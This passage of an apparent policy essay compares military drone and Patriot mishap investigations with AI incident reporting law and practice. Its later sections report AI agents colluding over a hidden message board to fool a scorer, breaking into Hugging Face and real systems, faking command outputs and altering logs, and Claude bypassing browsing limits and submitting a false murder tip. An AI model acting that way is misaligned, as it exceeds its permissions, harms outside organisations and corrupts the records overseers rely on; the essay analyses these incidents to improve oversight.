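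Fourteen years later, Feltman and colleagues wrote that the most apparent result of their study was the lack of human-factors information. Most reports by then gave the hours people had slept, worked and flown, but often left out what the operator had been doing just before the accident. The researchers also wanted to know whether crews had recently moved between day and night shifts, since a person can report eight hours of sleep and still have a badly disrupted body clock. They called the data on drone mishaps, including total losses, "rather inconsistent", which they said made proper analysis difficult. They had also seen only selected parts of each report, because the Army keeps some material out of the database for security reasons.

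## Ground robots, uncrewed boats and automated air defence

The Army knew so little about its drone losses partly because, until October 2003, it classed drones as vehicles rather than aircraft and investigated their crashes as ground accidents. Williams, writing in December 2004, added that the Navy had done something similar until recently, and that only the Air Force investigated drone losses in much detail.

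The vehicle label also put some losses in a lower accident class. The Army's rules at the time made the destruction of any aircraft a Class A accident, regardless of cost, but classed the loss of a vehicle by its cost alone, so the loss of a Shadow was only Class B.

All 56 accidents that Manning's team classified happened between January 1995 and February 2003, so the 17 with no known cause all came from the ground-accident system. The share attributed to human error was lower in the Army's later review, after it began investigating drones as aircraft, than in Manning's sample. A rise might have been expected, since the Pioneer figures were higher where the reports were fuller. The Army was flying different drones by then, which may fully explain the difference. But Feltman and colleagues found that the later reports also contained too little human-factors information, so investigators may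 have kept asking much the same questions after the change.

### What is known about ground robots

Ground robots are vehicles, so relabelling them would not move their accidents into the aviation system. The Army publishes no regular series of ground-robot investigations comparable to the Air Force's Reaper reports. One reason is that the robots are cheap. Losing a $100,000 bomb-disposal robot is a Class C mishap at today's thresholds if nobody is hurt, and it is not a mishap at all if an enemy bomb destroys the robot. Another reason is that the larger robotic vehicles the Army has tried out have mostly stayed on test ranges, where a breakdown is easily treated as a test result. The thin public record is therefore poor evidence that ground robots are safe.

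It also allows rumours to spread, as happened with SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. The next year Kevin Fahey, an Army official responsible for ground equipment, said that a gun had started moving when it was not meant to. Stories then circulated that the robots had turned their weapons on American troops and that the Army had withdrawn them. The manufacturer replied that the robots were still in Iraq and that the unintended movements had all happened in testing before deployment. It attributed them to faults such as a loose wire and a broken solder joint.

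The evidence that SWORDS robots moved without a command is good, because both the Army official and the company admitted it. The story that they threatened soldiers in Iraq has no comparable support. The explanation of the movements is less certain, since it comes from the company that built the robots.

### A drone boat under tow

Mishaps involving uncrewed boats are better documented, mostly because journalists have pursued them. On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a Navy test. The drone's engine started, and the drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy's preliminary investigation indicated that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the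 engine on". The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a human or a technical malfunction.

Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reproduces a fuller account from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The drone was a GARC, a 16-foot boat made by BlackSea Technologies, and ran autonomous control software from the defence contractor L3Harris. Its engine was in neutral, and a safety lock was supposed to keep the software from taking over until the boat was well out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock.

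Once the software was in control, it had to keep the drone at least 80 metres from every other object, but the drone was tied to a towboat. The drone sped up, slowed down and swung back and forth in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. Then, still on the line, it turned and came back at speed. Another towboat captain steered into its path to shield the person in the water, and a third boat completed the rescue. This took about three minutes, and the captain under threat had no means of taking over the drone.

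According to Manson, the safety investigation traced the accident to the operator's slip. The Navy told DefenseScoop that those involved had held a stand-down, a pause to review safety, and that it was adding safety procedures. Manson writes that rival companies would also start sharing safety lessons, and that the boats gained a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of the current mode. Both are sensible remedies for a slip, and adding them was in effect an admission that one mistaken message should not have been able to start the boat.

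The 80-metre rule deserves as much attention as the message. It is reasonable in open water, but no manoeuvre could satisfy it on a short towline. If the software was applying the rule, it was probably working as its designers had specified, in a situation that they had relied on the lock to prevent. Watchkeeper's landing software had a similar weakness, because it depended on a height check to keep a crude touchdown test from running in mid-air. The slip explains how the accident began, but neither it nor the rule explains the most dangerous minute, when the drone turned back towards the capsized boat. The rule should have driven the drone away, and Manson writes that the reason it turned back remains unclear.

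L3Harris pointed out that it did not employ the operator. This is relevant to who should pay, but it does not explain why one message was enough to cause the mishap.

By the usual measures, this was also a minor event. The captain escaped serious injury and declined medical attention, so its mishap class would be low unless the damage was expensive. Mishap classes measure only the harm that occurred, so they don't reflect the danger of a drone boat approaching someone in the water if another boat reaches the person first.

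### One drone boat hits another

A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled in a separate Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans reported the collision for Reuters in August 2025, with video. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat as a Corsair, made by BlackSea's rival Saronic, and the one that hit it as a GARC.

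The glitch may explain why the Corsair stopped, but it does not explain the collision, because an autonomous boat has to avoid a stopped boat whatever the reason it stopped. An investigator would want to know whether the GARC's sensors detected the Corsair and, if they did, why the software held its course. An investigator would also want to know whether someone had turned off collision avoidance for the test and whether anyone watching could have stopped the GARC, but the public accounts do not answer any of these questions.

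The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters. Jeans cites an unnamed person with direct knowledge, who attributed both the capsizing and the collision to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. This account is compatible with the operator's slip in the June accident, since the slip explains the command but not everything the boat did next. As an explanation of the July collision, it is so general that it would fit almost any accident with an autonomous boat.

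Two people told Jeans that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, had since paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The unit gave no reason, and L3Harris defended the safety of its product. The timing suggests that officials suspected the software, though the unit may have paused the contract to find out whether the software was at fault. The Navy also dismissed the admiral in charge of buying drone boats, but there is less reason to see that as punishment for the accidents. The Navy cited a loss of confidence after its inspector general had substantiated a complaint, and nothing in Jeans's account ties that complaint to the tests.

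*Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reports that American forces have since used three Corsair boats to attack a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran. If such a boat sinks near an enemy port because its software failed, the Navy may be unable to tell whether the software or enemy fire was the cause, and the loss may never enter the mishap record.

A cheaper civilian collision received a public investigation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent civilian agency. On 10 August 2024 a recreational motorboat on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot drone that was collecting water samples for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the American weather and ocean agency. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding*, puts the damage at $186,000 for the drone and $100,000 for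 the motorboat. In the armed forces, the combined damage would make this only a Class C mishap. Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that the NTSB found in October 2026 that the drone had been hard to detect and poorly monitored.

The agency also found that no standard covered how easily other boats should be able to perceive such a drone or how it should avoid collisions. Its work took more than two years and led to six recommendations. But outsiders now know more about why a water-sampling drone was run over on Lake Erie than about why one of the Navy's most advanced drone boats drove into another. This is because the civilian agency's job is to publish, not because of how serious the two collisions were.

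### The Tornado that looked like a missile

None of these boat accidents killed anyone, but automated target classification has. The best-documented cases involve Patriot, a crewed American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies each one, and in the case the British investigated, soldiers at the console decided to fire.

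Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was beginning its descent towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The battery's equipment sent an automatic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft answers with a coded reply, but received no answer. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

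A British board of inquiry spent a year on the case, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings. The board gave the immediate cause as the destruction of the aircraft by a Patriot missile, which explains little. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who announced the findings to Parliament, instead gave it as the battery misidentifying the Tornado and engaging it while following its rules for self-defence. This version identifies an action, but the explanation lies in the eight contributory factors, which the board did not rank. The board also did not say who was responsible for each factor, though this is fairly clear for most of them.

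| Contributory factor | What the board found | Who was best placed to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them | Whoever set up the software for Iraq |
| Rules of engagement | They were too weak to stop a crew firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft | American commanders |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | US Army trainers |
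| Autonomous battery operation | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | US Army planners |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used | The battery and its headquarters |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | British engineers |
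| Routing and airspace control | The return route took no account of where the Patriots were and where they could fire | Coalition air planners |
| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without IFF | Whoever wrote them |

In the fourth row, the board used "autonomous" to mean that a battery was operating by itself, connected to headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The computer's classification in the first row was autonomous in the usual sense.

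The board's wording distinguishes some of the factors. It concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the engagement, so the fault in the Tornado's IFF was a but-for cause. It said only that the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely. Even that may overstate their role, because the board thought the most likely fault was a failed power supply. If that failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 challenge either.

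Under the definitions that British panels use now, the fault in the Tornado might therefore rank as causal and several of the American factors as only contributory, but that ranking would be a poor guide to responsibility. The ground crew had tested the Mode 4 equipment before the flight, a British missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft had logged no fault, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The aircrew could follow the procedure for returning without IFF only if they knew they had none. Equipment also fails in war, so a classification system that treats silence as a sign of hostility has to allow for friendly aircraft that cannot answer, just as an autonomous boat has to allow for other boats that have stalled.

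The board found that the Patriot crew were fully trained and had followed their rules. It added that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But waiting would have been a bad decision if the aircraft had been a missile, and the crew had learned to engage early. The board therefore criticised the doctrine and the training, a conclusion consistent with those of the American boards that cleared crews for following a checklist.

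The board had less power over the remedy. The eight recommendations in the published summary deal mainly with matters that Britain controlled or shared, such as a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after takeoff, and none would narrow Patriot's classification criteria. For matters under American control, the board proposed sending the Americans its full report and having British liaison officers follow up on what they did. It praised the US Army's co-operation, although the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes part of the year's delay to difficulty in getting American technical data in a format that British systems could read.

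### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

In April 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a second aircraft, a US Navy fighter, and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that in a third incident a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

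The Defense Science Board (2005) examined Patriot's record in the war as a whole. Its full report is secret, but the public summary identifies three shortfalls behind the incidents. First, Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", which was unsurprising after similar results in many training exercises. Second, the air defence systems did not share information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's software, displays and operating methods were poorly suited to this war. The system operated largely automatically, and soldiers had learned to trust the software, as they would need to under a heavy missile attack.

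In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. A hypothetical system that recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. With 900 incoming missiles and the same number of flights and error rate, fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been false. Training a crew to trust the system therefore makes sense for a heavy missile attack but is dangerous in a war like the one in Iraq, even though the system is equally accurate in both. For alarms about anti-radiation missiles, the share that were false in Iraq was probably higher still, because all nine real targets were ballistic missiles.

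The board also noted that, with some 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft more than two million times. The two shootdowns, which killed three people, would then be a failure rate below one in a million.

It nevertheless called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success", because no ballistic missile had caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. That is right if success is measured by the missiles Patriot stopped, but two of the eleven targets that the summary describes Patriots engaging were friendly aircraft.

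### Where the two inquiries put the fault

Neither inquiry listed an error by the soldiers who fired, so they did not become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Both inquiries faulted the arrangements the soldiers worked under, but with different emphases. The British board examined the classification rules and found them much too broad for Iraq. The Defense Science Board's summary does not discuss those rules in any detail and put identification equipment first. Its remedies for Patriot itself included "more operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training.

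More operator control would not necessarily have saved the Tornado. The crew could already hold fire but had no reason to, because nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came through the system that had misclassified it. The British board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. A human check on an automated classification is of little use without another source of information, and the equipment that might have provided one here was still in transit.

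That finding applies more strongly to uncrewed systems, whose operators may know only what the machine sends them about a target. The point about false alarms also applies, because it depends on how rare real targets are, not on where the crew sits. The problem with the classification criteria applies as well. They were written long before the flight, for threats worldwide, and nobody had narrowed them for the war in which the battery would use them.

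The rules of engagement apply less well to uncrewed vehicles. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, believing their own lives were at stake. An uncrewed vehicle has no crew to protect. Unless it is guarding people nearby, its commanders can require a second source of identification before it fires, even when it seems to be under attack, and accept that they will sometimes lose the vehicle.

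## What mishap reporting implies for AI incident reporting

Crashes of uncrewed military aircraft now also appear in lists of AI incidents, which are events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Several organisations keep such lists, and some governments have begun to require companies to report these incidents. One list includes the loss of a YFQ-42A, General Atomics' uncrewed jet, in California on 6 April 2026, and a finding on the cause has been published.

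### One crash, two records

The OECD runs a monitor that collects press reports about AI and uses software to classify them. Its entry *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* labels the crash an "AI Incident". A machine-written rationale describes it as "a malfunction of the AI system or its integration" and counts both the wrecked drone and the interrupted flight tests as harm. The entry gives no more specific cause, but Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* reports that a joint review by the company and the Air Force traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

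Whether that was an AI failure depends on whether the autopilot counts as an AI system. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Finding a centre of gravity is ordinarily arithmetic, and a program that applies a formula written by engineers does not infer in the sense the definition intends. The autopilot would meet the definition if it used a trained model to estimate the aircraft's weight from the way it was flying. The company's announcement does not make clear which method the autopilot used.

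Based on the published finding, AI was aboard the jet but probably didn't cause the crash. If a person on the ground had given the jet the same orders in place of its mission-planning software, an autopilot with the wrong weight would probably have crashed it anyway. The OECD's label is defensible if the whole aircraft counts as the AI system, but counting such entries would give a misleading picture of how often AI fails.

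The timing of the entry is a bigger problem than the label. The entry describes flight testing as halted, so the software evidently generated the rationale before the review was over, when nobody outside the review could have known what had malfunctioned. An entry that recorded the event separately from its explanation could have been accurate both during and after the review.

| Field | Before the review | After the review |
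|---|---|---|
| Event | Aircraft destroyed shortly after takeoff, nobody hurt | Unchanged |
| Part that failed | Unknown | Autopilot |
| Did AI fail? | Unknown, though the aircraft carries AI | Probably not |
| Cause | Under investigation | Miscalculated weight and centre of gravity |
| Who found the cause | Nobody yet | General Atomics and the Air Force, jointly |
| Remedy | Flights paused | Software changed, flights resumed in May |

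The database should keep the middle column after the last one is filled in. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes the same argument about a different incident, because a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew, what changed and why, all of which a silent correction hides. The fifth row matters too, because a company's finding about its own aircraft deserves less weight than the same finding from an outsider.

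The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs with human editors, comes closer to this. It accepts reports of alleged harm and near harm, and it groups the press reports on one event under a single number. One scheme that annotators use to classify its incidents has separate fields for "known" and "potential" technical failures. Annotators could have entered an AI malfunction on the YFQ-42A in the "potential" field in April and removed it in May.

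### The rules in force in December 2026

Nobody is required to report incidents to either database, but Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

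Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply to yet because EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. That requirement took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

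California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the amount of computation used to train them. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

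- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage, turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

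Military systems mostly fall outside both laws. The AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it leaves even a civilian drone's flight software largely to aviation law. SB 53 has no general military exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and a drone's autopilot is not a frontier model. The databases have no such exclusions, so they are the only AI reporting systems that cover a crash like the YFQ-42A's, but they have no power to demand evidence.

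### Feature by feature

The table sets the US Air Force's practice beside the two databases and the two laws.

| Feature | Air Force mishaps | OECD monitor, AI Incident Database | Article 73 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cost, injury or a destroyed aircraft | Published or submitted accounts of harm, hazards or near harm | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | Four kinds of critical safety incident |
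| Deadline | About 30 days for the safety board's work | None | 15 days, sometimes 10 or 2 | 15 days, sometimes 24 hours |
| Preserving logs | Boards collect data and wreckage | None | Provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect the inquiry before telling the authority | No specific rule |
| Fact and opinion | In separate parts of the report | Often mixed, as in the YFQ-42A entry | No rule | No rule |
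| Protected testimony | Yes, for some witnesses to the safety board | None | None | Protection from retaliation, but no privilege for statements |
| Ranking of causes | Cause, then substantially contributing factors | Optional labels | Provider must investigate, but need not rank | None |
| Publication | Accident report usually public, safety findings withheld | Public | No general duty | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
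| Exposure data | Flight hours | None | None | None |

The two laws are mainly about notification. Fifteen days is quick, and a "reasonable likelihood" is a sensible threshold for an early warning, since a company that waited until a cause was more likely than not might wait for months. But the military rules mostly cover what happens after notification, which the AI laws barely address. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, but neither law creates anything like a board from outside the unit that had the mishap.

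### An outside inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in total investigating on OpenAI's premises. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

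Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators could say this with some confidence because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Accident boards have no comparable record of a pilot's reasoning. They can only ask the pilot about it afterwards, sometimes in an interview where the pilot has the rights of a suspect.

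The inquiry had some of an accident board's independence. METR took no payment, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out. But their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. That scope excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the remedies were adequate. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, but agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

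An Air Force board isn't wholly independent either, since the commander who appoints it runs the command that lost the aircraft. But its job is to explain the whole mishap. A board would have trouble naming any cause if it could study only six days of a longer episode, and only how the Reaper flew, not why the fault logic let bad commands through.

OpenAI investigated the failure of its safeguards itself. It describes its technical report as an effort to reconstruct what happened, understand why the safeguards failed and prevent a recurrence, with the security firm CrowdStrike checking key findings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company nonetheless found that its own training may have encouraged the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing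 or broken, and some received positive rewards for it.

That looks like a latent failure. A British panel could have listed the rewards as a contributory factor because they made the break-in more likely. It would then have had to decide whether the early warnings were also contributory factors, much as the Navy had to weigh the failures that preceded the USS Chancellorsville drone strike. In this case, the company under investigation made those judgements, and the outsiders were limited to the part of the events that reflected least on its management.

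It is also unclear whether any law required a report, though this was one of the most serious AI incidents of the year. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out two of SB 53's four categories, and the catastrophic-harm category requires far more damage than anyone has described. A lawyer could argue either side of whether the fourth category, deception of the developer, applies. The agents did try to conceal their cheating, but Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. Europe's AI Act may not have required a report either, because it exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and OpenAI describes the model that mainly drove the incident as an internal prototype that it never meant to release.

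### The tip that nobody noticed

Anthropic investigated unintended actions by its own Claude models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a token or fee requirement to reach some data, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

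Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website's records showed the tip marked as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned of it when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

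This incident would hardly count as a mishap by military standards, because nothing broke and nobody was hurt. But the way it happened seems similar to the accidents in the Watchkeeper reports. Anthropic had instructed Claude to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On a page with a form for murder tips, inventing a tip and sending it is a fairly natural reading of that instruction. Claude showed poor judgement, and whoever wrote the exercise had not ruled out real forms on live websites. The first inquiry's phrase, "as designed but not as intended", may describe part of this case too. The comparison is limited because people expect Claude to notice when its instructions are unwise, which nobody expects of a flight computer.

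The delay exposes a weakness in the laws' deadlines. A Reaper crash is noticed quickly, so it makes little difference whether a deadline runs from the crash or from its discovery. An AI agent's misstep may sit in a log that nobody reads. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the October cases came from a transcript review that began in July with cybersecurity tests, where the company expected the worst. Under both Article 73 and SB 53, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so a company that checked its logs once a year could meet a 15-day deadline every time.

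A longer gap appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four tests using an outside partner's exercise, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it broke into real systems. The company's first search found three of these incidents but missed the fourth, from January, which was discovered in August while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for outside review therefore helped before METR had read anything.

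AI developers therefore need a duty to look for incidents as well as a deadline for reporting them, whereas aviation can mostly do without the duty to look. The rule could give a developer, say, two weeks after a run to scan the records of any agent that had internet access, and a few days after a finding to notify whoever was affected. Under that rule, the Philadelphia police would have been notified in August at the latest.

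### Incidents per what?

Rijo points out that the October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, and the share of runs affected. Counting drone crashes without flight hours posed a similar problem, but AI companies are far better placed to solve it than the Army was because their systems log nearly everything.

Anyone reporting an incident rate still has to pick the right denominator. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four and no others as serious, or one in 120 million. The wider scan first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Among the flagged transcripts, the rate is one in 2.3 million.

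| Denominator | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests thought to have had possible internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged for signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider scan | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

All three rates are arithmetically correct, and the largest is more than 2,500 times the smallest. The wide scan was a good way to search for further incidents but is a poor basis for a rate, because most of its transcripts come from runs in which Claude was not attacking anything and could not have broken into a real system. Using them as the denominator is like dividing landing accidents by hours spent in the hangar. A safety engineer would want to divide by the number of hacking exercises that were actually connected to the internet, which is presumably smaller than any of the three denominators.

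An incident rate can be calculated for one recent case because the total number of runs is known. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the runs, or 21 per cent. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate for that set-up probably lies between about 11 and 35 per cent. This rate does not apply to ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and nobody has asked the model to attack anything. But it could be compared directly with a later model's rate on the same exercise, which is not possible with a list of press reports.

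### Secrecy

The strongest objection to copying the military's system of mishap reporting is that safety privilege keeps so much information from outsiders, and AI companies would welcome the same privilege.

Privilege can help investigators get candid statements. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by the time the company's findings came out. An engineer who had set up the agents' test environment would have good reason to speak cautiously. If that engineer knew that all the environments shared a storage cache and that nobody had thought it worth closing off, investigators would want to hear it at once. A promise that the statement could not be used against the engineer might be justified despite its drawbacks. In September, Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks of access, which the two can extend, and to let its staff share confidential information. Those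 terms are much more generous than six days of access, but permission to share information does not protect staff from having their statements used against them.

The secrecy of military safety findings doesn't transfer to AI. When a safety board finds a bad washer, the Air Force owns every other console that might have one, so a privileged recommendation can reach everyone who needs it. The AI industry has no single owner. If OpenAI learned that rewarding agents for exploiting broken tools leads to break-ins and didn't share the finding, Anthropic and Google could each have a break-in before learning the same thing. Britain's practice of publishing recommendations suits AI better. SB 53, by contrast, exempts incident reports from California's public records law and provides only for an anonymised annual summary.

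Some redaction would still be necessary. Anthropic has a good reason for not naming organisations with weak servers, and the same reason justifies withholding details that would help someone repeat an attack, but not the number of incidents or how the company found them.

### Thresholds that miss near misses

The military classifies mishaps by financial cost and injuries, and lawmakers have largely copied this in the AI laws. Cost and injuries are poor measures of how alarming an AI incident is, as they were for the drone boat that turned back towards a capsized towboat. Claude's invented murder tip did no harm because the website filed it as spam, but with a different filter, a detective might have spent a week on it.

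A threshold for AI could depend instead on whether the AI reached systems outside its assigned task, got around a restriction or tampered with a record. This rule would cover the Hugging Face break-in and the false tip, but also a great many trivial cases. Fortune reports that Anthropic traced most of its October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. An agent might do this in small ways hundreds of times a day.

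Because there are so many incidents, most reports should require only a little information. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting the investigations or at least reviewing them. Civil aviation has long worked in a similar way. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and errors from pilots and controllers, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. Civil aviation's system is a better model for reporting near misses than the military's mishap classes.

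### Behaviour that cannot be replayed

Investigators can short a console's pins or close a fuel valve again and expect the same result. A language model may act differently when given the same prompt again, which seems to deprive investigators of their best tool, reproducing the failure.

Investigators may need many reruns to reproduce a model's misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 21 per cent of runs, as Mythos 5 did in the British exercise, ten reruns would still show nothing wrong almost one time in ten, so ten clean runs prove little. If the behaviour appears once in a thousand runs, an investigator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. That is a lot for a human crew in a simulator, but perhaps not for a company that can scan 481 million transcripts.

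Replays can also help show whether a factor was a but-for cause. Anthropic tested the obvious defence of Claude in the break-ins, that it believed it was in a simulation, by altering a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This weakens the claim that the mistaken belief was a but-for cause, at least for that transcript. The configuration error remains one, since without internet access the model could not have reached anyone's systems. Accident boards use simulators in the same way, as in the Victorville inquiry.

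The Hugging Face case is harder. Rerunning one agent would not recreate 1,200 of them reading one another's messages, and a different early message might have changed what the whole group did. The records were also less trustworthy than a drone's. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent of the set, contained false outputs because an agent had deliberately made it look as though one command had run when another had. The examples the investigators saw were crude tests and easy to spot. Agents also tried to edit transcripts after the fact and changed some logs, though the investigators found no successful change to the records they relied on. A Reaper's data can be wrong, but no board has had to consider whether the aircraft falsified it deliberately. Investigations of AI agents therefore need at least one copy of the logs stored where the agents can't write to it.

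Investigators also need access to the model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype that had done most of the damage and barred its own researchers from using it, so METR's team could not query it. This is understandable as a security measure, as was the decision to demolish the Reaper that came down in the desert in August 2025. Demolishing the Reaper destroyed evidence, but the encrypted model still exists, and OpenAI could let an investigator run it again under security controls.

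## Who can be held responsible

Even if investigators could explain a mishap completely, people could still disagree about who should answer for it. "Responsible" has at least four meanings, and finding that someone caused a mishap does not settle whether they are responsible in the other senses.

| Kind of responsibility | What someone has to show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | An act or omission helped bring about the mishap | The investigation board |
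| Moral | The person could have foreseen the harm and acted otherwise, and should have | Nobody officially |
| Disciplinary | The person broke a rule or fell below the service's standard | A commander or a court-martial |
| Legal | A person or organisation broke a legal duty, and no immunity applies | A court |

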